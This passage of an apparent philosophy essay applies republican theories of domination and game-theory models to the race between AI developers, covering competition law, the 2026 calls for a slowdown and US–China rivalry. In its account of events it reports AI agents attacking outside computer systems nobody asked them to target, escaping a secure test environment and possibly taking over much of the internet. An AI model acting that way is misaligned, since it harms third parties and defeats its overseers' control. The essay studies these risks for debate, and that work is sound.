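The reply is less convincing about the three masters. Lovett and Pettit say that the masters dominate the slave only if they already know enough to act together. Otherwise, he has reason to fear that they will *acquire* a power over him, which is a different complaint. But three people who know one another may need only one conversation to acquire that power. Simpson had already argued that a distinction like this cuts republicanism off from its original appeal, that a free person need not ingratiate herself with anyone. The leading AI developers resemble the three masters more than they resemble strangers in a park, since they are few and watch one another closely.

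### A game with two outcomes

*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) uses game theory to make the reply more exact. In one of its examples, two strangers could stop a woman from travelling freely through town, but only by acting together. Each decides whether to contribute to the effort without seeing the other's choice. A contributor loses *c* whether or not the effort succeeds. If both contribute, she stays at home and each stranger gains *v*, which measures how much he wants her stopped. Otherwise, she travels freely.

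Suppose *c* is 1 and *v* is 3 for both strangers. If both contribute, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. A stranger who contributes alone loses 1 and gains nothing. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the first stranger's payoff.

| | Second stranger contributes | Second stranger does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **First stranger contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **First stranger does nothing** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

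An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player would gain by changing on his own. If both strangers contribute, each would lose by backing out, since he would get 0 instead of 2. If neither contributes, each would lose by starting, since he would get −1 instead of 0. Both situations are therefore equilibria, and which one the strangers end up in depends on what each expects of the other, not on what they want. With these numbers, contributing is worthwhile for a stranger only if he thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of contributing too.

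Raising *v* does not guarantee that the strangers will stop her. Even if each would gain 1,000 from stopping her, a stranger who is sure the other will do nothing still expects to lose 1 by contributing. The example is also unusually favourable to cooperation, because each knows what the other wants and neither can benefit without contributing. In a larger group, people often hope that others will do the work.

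Ingham and Lovett conclude that a group has the ability to block a person's choice only if it meets two conditions. First, she would give way if the members acted together, even though she would prefer not to. Second, the members would act together if each of them wanted her stopped and cared enough. The strangers always meet the first condition, but they meet the second only in the equilibrium where they can count on each other. In the other equilibrium they are what Ingham and Lovett call a mere multitude, which dominates nobody.

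A group with this ability dominates only if nothing sufficiently constrains it. Ingham and Lovett say that people may ignore the possibility of a hostile group if ruling it out publicly would change nobody's behaviour. Hardly anyone would act differently if she learned for certain that her flatmate was not willing to go to prison to lock her in. But if a husband has the legal right to stop his wife from working, employers may not bother to recruit her, even if she is sure that he would never use it, because they do not know that.

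Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, object that this fails to free the theory from probability, which was Ingham and Lovett's aim, and that it misses clear cases of domination. The nurse in Lima might be such a case, because she can do so little about the racers that proof of their good intentions might not change anything she does. Ingham and Lovett could answer that such proof would change what other people do, including the officials deciding whether to regulate AI.

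### Why competing firms dominate nobody

Ingham and Lovett apply their test to a market. A monopolist that took an interest in what a customer bought could refuse to sell to her or charge more than she could pay, so it would dominate her. In a perfectly competitive market, no firm is large enough to affect the price, though all the firms together could raise it by producing less. A firm that cut its output alone would lose sales and leave the price almost unchanged, so none will do so unless it expects the rest to follow. However much the firms wanted to control the customer, they would fail, so on this account they don't dominate her, singly or together.

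Ingham and Lovett add that markets seldom stay competitive unless the law forbids firms to fix prices. The law stops firms from solving the problem that keeps them a multitude, although it remains physically possible for them all to cut production. Consumers who want to boycott a firm face no such law, and an advocacy group can turn them into a team that may dominate the firm. This seldom troubles republicans, who do not care about the freedom of corporations for its own sake. Ingham and Lovett are more troubled by the boycotts of shops that voluntarily desegregated during the civil rights era.

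This looks like good news for the racers. If competing firms dominate nobody because they can't coordinate, perhaps competing AI developers don't either.

### The race reverses the game

Ingham and Lovett mention that the players in their game could be companies, but they do not discuss AI. The application to AI that follows concerns a danger that remains unless all the leading racers slow down. If a racer could remove part of the danger by slowing down alone, it alone would control that part, which an agent-centred republican could judge separately.

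The same game can describe two racers if "contributing" means slowing down. A racer that slows down loses 1 in progress. If both slow down, the danger passes and each gains 3, because the racers are exposed to it too. The payoffs are those in the table, so there are again two equilibria, one in which both racers slow down and one in which neither does.

The woman who wants to travel is safe when the strangers fail to cooperate, but the nurse is in danger when the racers do. The racers don't have to organise to endanger her, since each need only carry on racing, but they would have to organise to hold back.

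The numbers may overstate the prospects for mutual restraint because they leave out what a racer could win by pressing on while its rival slows. If that prize is worth more than 2, a racer does better by pressing on whatever its rival does, and mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. How far racers can coordinate is an empirical question.

Under a strict reading of Ingham and Lovett's test, racers who will press on regardless are a team that can endanger the nurse, even though they have never agreed on anything. They meet the condition about her giving way because she has to live with the danger if they all press on. They also meet the condition about acting together. If each of them wanted to endanger her and cared enough, each would press on, because each is going to press on anyway.

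This can't be what Ingham and Lovett intended. Their test is whether people would act together if they wished to, and in their examples the answer shows whether the outcome depends on those wishes. In the race the outcome may not depend on them, because the racers would endanger the nurse if they wanted to, but also if each of them wanted her to be safe. Ingham and Lovett's definition of domination requires an ability to frustrate a choice "deliberately", which might exclude racers like these, but their test doesn't require that people be able to hold back.

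### Does power require being able to hold back?

If the ability to harm is enough for power, the racers together hold power over the nurse, and without any outside check they dominate her. If power also requires the ability to spare her, they together dominate her only if each of them caring enough about her safety would lead them all to slow down.

The concept of domination started from the idea that a kindly master's slave does as he likes only by permission. This is the main reason to require that dominators be able to hold back, since someone who cannot withhold interference cannot give permission. Pettit's doorkeeper can leave the doors open or shut them, and there would be no point in staying on his good side if he could only shut them. Lovett and Pettit write that two would-be attackers become a team when they are in a position to form a will "either to interfere with A or not". Developers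 who cannot stop racing are not in that position, because they have no such choice to make together.

Competing developers can all slow down tomorrow in the sense that nothing prevents them, but in that sense the customers in a café can all attack the next person who comes in. Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson that a group has an ability only if its members know enough about one another to use it. They must then require the same knowledge for an ability to refrain as for an ability to attack. On Simpson's own test, the developers would have both abilities, but everybody would also be subject to countless masters.

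A possible counterexample is a slave-owner who flies into rages he cannot control. His slave can gain nothing by pleading with him, yet is surely not free of him. The example is weaker than it looks, because the owner still decides whether to sell the slave, feed him badly or send him to the fields. If the rages were the whole relationship, the owner would be more like a dangerous animal than a master.

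A more serious worry is that racers could escape the charge by making themselves unable to stop. A driver who rips out his own brakes is still answerable for the crash. But he could have avoided it before he removed them, so a republican can say that he had power over the other people on the road at that point. Likewise, racers who helped defeat a rule that would have slowed them all had some power to spare the nurse, even if they have since lost it.

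The requirement therefore seems right, at least for domination. A racer that cannot remove the shared danger may still control other dangers by itself, and the shared danger may still be unjust. But whether the racers dominate the nurse together depends on how they would behave if they all wanted her to be safe. If they would slow down, and are pressing on only because they do not care enough, then her safety is at their joint discretion.

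### Polluters on a river

In *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, Jaarte rejects the assumption that only an agent or a team can dominate. In the central example, Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, and Bart fishes downstream. Neither plant's waste alone would harm the fish, but together the two form a poison. Alice tells Bart she will stop dumping if he pays her costs of $1,000 a month. Andy, who may not even know she exists, makes the same offer. Bart has no legal remedy, so he pays one of them.

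Alice and Andy share no plan and do not form a team. Jaarte calls them a diffuse collective and argues that they dominate Bart anyway. If they had formed a single company, Bart would have had the same choices and no more say over what they did. In both cases his living depends on powerful people he cannot hold to account, which makes it hard for him to see himself as their equal.

On Jaarte's definition, a diffuse collective dominates someone if its members share a tendency to behave in ways that together amount to uncontrolled interference with her basic liberties. The members must be identifiable through a category the public already recognises, such as pollution. This condition separates Alice and Andy from their customers, who also help to cause the harm. The victim must also lack a similar power over the members. Without this last condition, almost everyone in a modern economy would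 dominate almost everyone else.

Jaarte is mainly interested in investors who move their money abroad when a government proposes higher taxes. Fear of such an exodus helped turn François Mitterrand's French government away from many of its plans in the 1980s. Jaarte answers the excuse that competition left an investor no choice by comparing him to a killer, who is still a murderer even if someone else would have shot the victim a second later. Jaarte adds that victims can lack control over a power even when the people who hold it have no reasonable option but to interfere. So Jaarte would not require those racing to develop AI to be able to hold back in order to count as dominating others.

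The definition seems to fit the race well. Each racer tends to press on when its rivals do, the public already talks about an "AI race", and the nurse can do nothing comparable to the racers in return. But Jaarte counts only *actual* interference by diffuse collectives. Only their behaviour unites them, so no group exists to hold a power that it doesn't use. Jaarte also says that people interfere with someone when they change what it is rational for her to do. Bart must pay or lose his living, but nobody has made the nurse an offer, and the race may not change what it is rational for her to do.

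She could reply that the race has already replaced her safe options with riskier ones. If that counts as interference, Jaarte's account can explain her complaint about the danger. But it can't explain why she should object to unorganised racers who could endanger her but so far have not, which is the same complaint the kindly master's slave had. Jaarte accepts this limitation and does not mind if sceptics speak of "quasi-domination" instead.

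The river case may not require a new theory. As long as Bart has paid nobody, Andy is going to dump his waste, so Alice's decision determines whether the fish die. The same is true of Andy's decision, given what Alice is going to do. An agent-centred republican could therefore say that each of them has power over Bart until he buys one of them off. The nurse's position is different because no single racer can remove the shared danger by slowing down if the others press on. The race is therefore a better example of harm without a master than the river is.

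### The cartel that makes people safer

If the leading developers agree to slow down and set up an office to inspect their laboratories and punish cheats, the danger to the nurse falls. But the developers can now decide together how much danger she will face, and they can change their minds. They have become a team, or a group agent if the office makes judgements of its own. If nobody outside checks them, Lovett and Pettit's theory implies that the cartel dominates her, even though she is safer than before. The developers did not dominate her together while they were rivals who could not stop.

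In an ordinary market, firms that agree on prices gain power over their customers and also make them worse off. A law against such agreements helps the customers on both counts, so cartels don't pose the same problem for the theory. In the AI race, agreement gives developers the power to protect outsiders as well as the power to endanger them. A law that prevented all agreement would stop the developers from becoming the nurse's joint master, but it would also leave her in danger.

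Jaarte's account avoids this result if exposing the nurse to danger counts as interference, because the rivals would then dominate her before they formed a cartel. But the account gives up the idea that domination is subjection to a will, which provides the clearest way to distinguish the race from a hurricane.

The result is less damaging than it first appears. If a king hangs the bandits who roam the countryside, villagers may be much safer, but they may also have a master for the first time. Republicans never denied that a king could bring peace. They thought people should put him under the law, and that view gives no reason to bring back the bandits. Similarly, the nurse has good reason to want the developers to agree, and to want somebody other than the developers to be able to overrule them.

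The cartel example does count against the view that the racers owe outsiders only freedom from domination. On that view, rivals could meet their obligations about the shared danger simply by remaining unable to agree. The nurse needs some other complaint against them for that danger, and she can accuse them of injustice.

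## Whether firms and states in the race could do otherwise

On the agent-centred view, an AI developer dominates the nurse in Lima only if it has a real choice about the danger it puts her in. Developers often reply that their rivals would carry on without them. That could mean that a developer cannot stop, or only that stopping would not make her any safer.

### Five developers

Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance every year of causing a catastrophe that reaches everyone. The chance that all five get through a year safely is 0.98 to the power of five, or about 90.4 per cent, which leaves a 9.6 per cent chance of a catastrophe. If one of them stops, the danger to the nurse depends on what the other four do.

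| What happens | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| All five carry on | 9.6% |
| One stops and the others carry on unchanged | 7.8% |
| One stops and the others take over half of its share | 8.7% |
| One stops and the others take over all of its share | 9.6% |
| All five stop | 0% |

If the others carry on unchanged, a developer that stops reduces the risk by about 1.8 percentage points. It cannot make the nurse safe, but it fully controls its own part of the risk. That is a lot of power, because if the catastrophe killed everyone on earth, 1.8 points would amount to about 150 million expected deaths a year.

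The others might instead take over its whole share, perhaps by hiring its engineers and winning its customers. Each of the four would then pose a risk of about 2.5 per cent, and the nurse would be no better off. The developer could still stop its own work, but this would change only who endangers her.

If all five stop, the danger disappears. Together they control all of it, as long as they are able to act together.

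Nobody knows the real figures. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Spread evenly over ten years and five developers, 10 per cent is about one chance in 500 per developer per year. This is a tenth of the risk in the example, but still far too large to dismiss like the risk a frisbee player imposes.

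The row of the table closest to the truth depends on how rivals respond when one developer holds back. Economists and others have built several models of these responses.

### Models of the race

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest ability minus care. The less care the winner takes, the more likely a disaster is.

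A team that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win, but teams that are close together are tempted to skip some. The temptation grows with enmity, Armstrong and his colleagues' term for how much each team minds a rival's victory. At the highest level of enmity, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Even then, any team could take every precaution and accept that it would probably lose.

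Each team in this model chooses only once, so it cannot make slowing down conditional on a rival slowing down too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Unless that happens, each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

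Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on the hazard racing poses to the firms themselves. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, joint restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria, as in the game with two strangers that Ingham and Lovett describe. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

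One of their examples uses these numbers and a hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead faces a rival that will never slow down. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and then races again, its expected profits are 0.3396 times its current profits. If it races throughout, they are 0.3448 times its current profits. The leader therefore races, even though slowing would cost it only about 1.5 per cent of its expected profits. A firm that refused such a small sacrifice could hardly say it had no choice. The slowdown in this example is only temporary, though, and a real one might cost much more.

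*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. Its competitors race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is", because the catastrophe would hurt all of them and so cancels out of each one's decision. This is close to the table row in which the others take over the whole share. A racer that expects to suffer the disaster whoever causes it gains no safety by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses does make everyone safer, at least until its rival catches up. The two models therefore differ on whether one racer's restraint reduces the risk, which determines how much control a single racer has.

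Gan (2026) quantifies that control in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three companies are approaching the point at which AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A larger share gets it there sooner but leaves less time for safety research. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5.

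| | Share spent on capability research | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One holds back alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves only about 27 per cent of what the common rule would. But it still reduces the risk by 18 percentage points, so even a company that says it has no control over the risk has a great deal.

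In Gan's model, the restrained company's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1 per cent. But it becomes more likely to survive, and by Gan's payoff formula its expected payoff is only about a fifth lower than if it raced. The formula assumes that a company that misses the prize still has a valuable business. It leaves out revenue and investors, so it cannot show whether a real company would go bankrupt.

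Gan also asks what pushes the companies to race. Some of the pressure arises because each ignores the harm a disaster would do to the other two, but for a company deciding whether to accept another month's delay, most of it comes from the prize. The source of the pressure matters because a company that gives up a prize is in a very different position from a jailer with a gun at his head. Gan's result is not independent evidence about real companies, because Gan assumed how fast they race and then made the contest strong enough to explain that speed.

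Rivals might also speed up when one company holds back a little. In Gan's model, this happens if the prize is less than a certain multiple of the business that each company keeps anyway. That multiple is three with three companies and fifteen with five, so a little restraint by one company in a five-company race could easily make the others hurry.

Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk from racing is 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. But Gan, like Fudenberg and Koh, counts only the companies' own losses from a disaster. The common rule therefore sets the pace that suits the three companies best and takes no account of the nurse's life. A risk that is "low" compared with a firm's profits might be very high for her. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would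 be easier to sustain if firms cared about other people's losses too.

### What the racers say about their choices

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the whole field.

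Companies under the competitive pressure they described may still be able to slow down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His comment is about willingness, and nothing in it implies that a company would be unable to stop. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which assumes that the companies have some room to act.

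In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, such an assurance would not help, since each side does better by pressing on even if it is certain that the other will hold back. If the companies would slow down once they had the assurance, their situation is more hopeful, because mutual restraint is then an equilibrium as well as mutual racing.

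Martin also points to the stock market. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and the share prices of AI companies fell in the week their leaders called for a slowdown. This is good evidence that restraint is expensive.

Those calls began on 12 September with Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

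Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. This step makes a company easier to check but does not slow it down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, expressed support within a day.

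In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. The law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, so Anthropic could slow down without falling behind them.

In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". He evidently thinks his company could stop, even if it could not make everyone else do so. His reasons for carrying on are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks it can be safe. These may be good reasons, but weighing them and deciding to go on is a choice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue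 or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but he would be unlikely to say it if he thought competition had left him no choice.

### Does competition law stand in the way?

Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to slow down looks much like that. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI. They argue that the executives' public replies to Amodei formed part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

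Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down for safety, which they call a "shortcut." They do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from competition law.

It is uncertain how a court would treat a real agreement to slow down. American courts condemn some agreements between rivals outright, such as price-fixing, but judge many others by the "rule of reason", which examines an agreement's purpose and its actual effects on competition. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition lawyers and other experts whether AI companies needed special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption. Many thought the rule of reason could deal with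 genuine safety cooperation, but wanted government agencies to say in advance what they would allow.

One respondent doubted that agencies or courts may weigh safety against competition at all, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected this defence. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to explain why their case was different.

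Gan suggests distinguishing standards for the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The distinction is sensible but may not satisfy the subscribers, who complain that slower research would give them a worse product for their money.

Competition law therefore makes joint restraint risky without clearly forbidding it. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law before starting to work on safety assurances. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. The government could remove much of the legal risk by granting one, or it could limit the speed of development itself, so that the companies would not need their own agreement. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

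### Did anyone slow down?

Curi and colleagues report that OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after the attack on Hugging Face. In late September, according to a Fortune headline, it paused training again because its agents escaped a secure test environment for a second time.

Curi and colleagues quote an early September blog post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company was good enough at making its AI behave as intended, or at monitoring it, to responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer.

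The first pause came before Amodei's essay, so OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to agree to slow down. The pauses are the best evidence that a leading developer can hold back on its own, but they are weaker evidence that one would give up its place in the race. A company has its own reasons to stop work when its agents escape, and it can pause one part of its work while continuing the rest. OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, soon after the attack on Hugging Face.

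The companies' joint response went no further. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

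Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, checks of this kind could make the race somewhat safer but would not slow it, because each company would still gain as much from getting ahead. Companies might even respond to more productive safety research by going faster, which would undo between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

On the day of the signing, Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company also launched a range of products that day meant to let AI act more independently, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

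### Why critics distrust the calls

Many people doubted that the executives meant what they said in September. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was seeking rules that served itself and not the public. Chinese analysts made a similar charge in the Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong says the leaders want to turn a temporary technical lead into lasting barriers for other firms, and Liu Dian says established companies can afford safety tests and audits more easily than small ones.

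The Global Times is state media in China, which has its own position in the race to defend, and the article praises the openness of Chinese models. But some of its evidence does not depend on trusting the newspaper. It lists Anthropic's contracts for computing power, including more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, and cites the Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic was urging others to slow down but had not slowed its own work.

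In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), another Global Times article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that "no company will actually slow down", because each wants the others to slow while it keeps running.

If the critics are right, the companies have more freedom than they claim. A company that uses the language of safety to protect its lead is pursuing a strategy, and one that could slow down but would rather its rivals did so has a choice. The critics give reasons to distrust the executives' motives, but they do not show that the executives are powerless. Even if those motives are selfish, a common speed limit could still help the nurse, provided it bound the leaders.

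In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a different criticism of Amodei. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. On this view, even if the pressure on each company is real, governments could relieve it. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei called for the race to slow while his company was winning it.

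### Firms: unable or unwilling?

A developer is unable to stop if it lacks the means or if stopping would leave it with no acceptable option. It is unwilling if it has an acceptable alternative but prefers to race. On the evidence of 2026, the leading firms are mostly unwilling rather than unable. OpenAI paused its work and remained a leading developer, Amodei says Anthropic would stop in some circumstances, and even the people suing the companies accept that each may slow down by itself.

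The best evidence that companies could not do otherwise concerns a long stop, which would be much harder to survive than a pause. A company that has promised to spend tens of billions of dollars on computers might be unable to pay if its revenue stopped growing. But the companies took on these commitments themselves, many of them while warning about the dangers of the race. Even if the commitments now keep them from stopping, they had a choice when they signed the contracts. A company can also slow down without closing, and nothing in Amodei's proposals would prevent it from selling the models it already has.

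So an agent-centred republican can reasonably conclude that each leading developer has a real choice about its own contribution to the danger. Competition penalises restraint, just as a factory owner who treats his workers better risks lower profits. It is much less certain how far one company's restraint would reduce the overall danger. Gan's model suggests that it would help, though far less than a common rule. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a racer no reason to expect much from unilateral restraint, and the pauses of 2026 were too limited to settle the question.

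The companies also became more able to act together during the year, which brought them closer to being a capable team in Lovett and Pettit's sense. Before September, each company could say it did not know whether its rivals wanted to slow down. The executives' public replies made that harder to say, although the replies may not have been sincere.

The companies still lacked a reliable way to act on a shared wish to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh show why this matters by adding a delay between when a firm builds a new model and when its rival finds out. A longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead in secret, which makes restraint harder to sustain at middling levels of risk. Evaluators inside every company could shorten the delay. If the companies let evaluators in and agreed on a limit, they would jointly have the power to spare the nurse, which they could plausibly deny having before.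 Companies that refuse to let evaluators in will be partly responsible for their inability to trust one another.

### States: the argument from China

American officials make the same excuse for their country. Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not halt AI development without losing its edge over China. Even Amodei told CBS News that the hardest problem for his proposal was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

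Bessent's "can't" is literally false. The American government has legal ways to restrain companies on its own territory, and no rival company can put it out of business for using them. He seems to mean that a pause would be pointless or too dangerous. It would be pointless if Chinese developers took over the American share of the risk, as in the fourth row of the table, and too dangerous if a China with better AI could threaten the United States.

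Both claims could be true. Qi cites a Stanford report that found a performance gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, which makes it more plausible that Chinese developers would quickly fill the space that American ones left. But a government with a close rival could still adopt some restraints without giving up the race, such as requiring a short delay before a new model helps to build its successor. Johnson worries about losing a "competitive edge", which is much less serious than being conquered, because a state can survive coming second in an industry.

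Governments therefore have a somewhat better excuse than companies, because national security may really be at stake. But the evidence does not show that the United States has no choice. Its government has more options than any company, since it could slow all American developers at once and remove the legal doubts about joint restraint. Trump has instead treated American leadership in AI as central to his legacy and promised not to "stifle" the technology.

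China's freedom to act is harder to judge. In response to Amodei, its Foreign Ministry called for open and inclusive development of AI and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hinder good international governance. The ministry did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. Chinese officials may fear an American lead as much as Bessent fears a Chinese one, but their fear would be no better evidence of being unable to stop than his is.

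The two governments have shown that they can cooperate a little. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit the pace of AI development, but an offer to slow down together, with inspections on both sides, would test Bessent's claim. If China refused, the American government would have a much stronger case that it could not make the nurse safe by holding back. If neither government makes such an offer, each can keep citing the other's presumed refusal without finding out whether the other would refuse.

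## What sets outsiders apart from racers who face the same danger

An AI disaster that reached everyone would kill the system's builders as well as a nurse in Lima. If danger alone made the nurse dominated, the builders would be dominated too.

Outsiders and racers have much in common. In the example of five equally dangerous developers, one that stopped while the others carried on unchanged would remove less than a fifth of the danger it faces. Its executives are in much the same position as the nurse with respect to the remaining danger.

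Sharing the danger gives a developer a strong reason to be careful, just as a bus driver who would die in a crash has a better reason to watch the road than someone steering the bus by remote control. But the driver still decides how much risk to take to keep to the timetable, and the passengers may have no say in it. Republican theorists don't count a motive, even the wish to stay alive, as a check on that power.

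### Two people with guns

The philosopher Andreas Schmidt argued in *Domination without Inequality?* (2018) that people can dominate each other. Suppose two neighbours own guns and live far from any police. Either could shoot the other, and neither controls whether the other does. If a person is dominated whenever someone has uncontrolled power over him, the neighbours dominate each other even though they are equals. Fear of return fire may keep them both peaceful, but only while each cares more about his own life than about killing his neighbour.

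Gädeke replies that one person can dominate another even when each threatens the other equally, and that the domination need not be mutual. In the sexist society she describes, a woman could carry a gun to defend herself against the mugger in the park. Other people would still let him get away with attacking women, so he would still dominate her. Gädeke thinks this woman needs "an institutional status", which a gun cannot give her.

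Neither philosopher was writing about AI, but their views have different implications for the race. On Schmidt's view, racers can dominate one another as well as outsiders, provided that each has a real choice about the danger it creates. The nurse can still complain of being dominated, even though she is one of many victims. The executives can make the same complaint about their rivals, but unlike the executives, she has no comparable power over the people who endanger her.

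On Gädeke's view, to count as dominated, outsiders have to show that they have a lower standing than the racers. Facing the same danger as the racers neither supports nor undermines their claim to be dominated. In her park example, the men face the same gun as the women, but only the women are dominated.

The American and Chinese governments seem to treat each other as parties worth listening to. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear-weapons decisions, and that in September they set up a dialogue and an emergency channel for advanced AI. They therefore look more like Schmidt's neighbours than a master and a slave.

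Gädeke might still find domination between the racers. She thinks that the strong dominate the weak wherever effective institutions are missing, even if the balance of force is unstable. The United States has some power over China, its rival, because it can limit how many advanced chips, a vital input, China can buy. A US rule published in the Federal Register allowed licensed sales of certain advanced chips to China from January 2026. One condition was that shipments of a chip to China and Macau should not exceed half of the shipments to customers in the United States.

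Schmidt's and Gädeke's views suggest outsiders would not solve their problem by joining the race. If a sixth developer in another country took the same risks as the other five, the yearly danger in the example would rise from 9.6 to 11.4 per cent. That country's government would control part of the danger, but its citizens would be less safe than before. Schmidt could say they had joined a system of mutual domination, and Gädeke could say they had acquired a weapon instead of a status.

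### Gains, exits, seats and levers

One obvious difference between racers and outsiders is that racers profit from the race, but this has little to do with domination. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report Anton Leicht's argument that states without a leading developer suffer AI's disruptive effects while capturing few of its gains. This is a good complaint about fairness. But a master could pay his slave well without freeing him. Similarly, the nurse may save hours a week by using a chatbot for her paperwork, but this gives her no more say over what its developer does next.

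Nobody can escape a worldwide catastrophe, so the ability to leave does not separate the nurse from the executives. It matters more in other cases of domination, such as a worker's dependence on an employer. A racer can leave the race, but this only gives it control over the danger it adds.

Outsiders also depend on the racers for access to AI, and some of them can protect themselves against this dependence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner anywhere. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. The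 French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

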